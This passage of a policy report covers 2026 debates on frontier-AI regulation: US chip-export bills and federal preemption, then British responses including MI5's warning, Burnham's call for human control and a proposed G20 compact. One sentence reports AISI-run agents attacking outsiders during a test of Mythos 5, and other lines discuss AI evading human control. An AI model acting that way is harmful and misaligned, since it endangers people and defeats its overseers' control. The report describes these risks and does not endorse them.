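The Senate held a hearing on 30 September, the day after the signing, but Congress passed no law on testing frontier models before December. Congress had appeared deadlocked in mid-September, according to RTL Today. Some members wanted to move quickly, and others feared that heavy regulation would hold back innovation and growth.

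The bills that Amodei backed in November concerned computer chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which were part of the debate over the annual defence bill. In June Amodei had described the MATCH and AI Overwatch bills as good steps towards tighter controls on exports to China. The case for the bills rests on a future capability, but the concern is which country will have the strongest AI, and the bills would put no safety duty on American developers.

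The controls still matter to the argument about pace. Trump objects that slowing down would let China catch up. Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Someone who doubts that the controls work should therefore also doubt that slowing down is safe.

Members of Congress also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws, the question on which the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in 2025. Amodei wants any federal bill to mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models but would accept a single national rule on deepfakes, content labels and child safety. His approach would give states the most freedom to regulate the least understood dangers. That makes sense if states are to experiment while the evidence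 is poor, but parents and victims of deepfakes might reasonably ask why their states should lose the power to protect them.

### Britain

In Britain the security services gave the first warnings. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned in his annual speech of possible future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. No incident had prompted his warning, which contrasts with the view of the House of Lords committee that had thought fears for human existence exaggerated.

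Nine months later, agents run by AISI, a British government body, attacked outsiders during a test of Mythos 5. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill.

On 30 November, the day Amodei's third essay appeared, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He warned that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. His stated reason was a future capability, much the same one that had moved Amodei in September. A Cabinet committee chaired by Burnham will deal with AI.

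Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Disclosure and independent checks would help with present harms too, so a government that doubts Burnham's forecast could still sign.

Burnham did not promise the bill that the committee wanted. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, a December 2026 article in Business Quarter, reports that he indicated international principles should come first. One reason for this order is that a British law could do little about a model that a company trains and runs in California. But an international agreement may come too late if a tipping point is near. A compact agreed towards the end of 2027 would come after the 6 to 12 months that Amodei gave in September,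 and each country would still have to turn it into law before it could bind a company.
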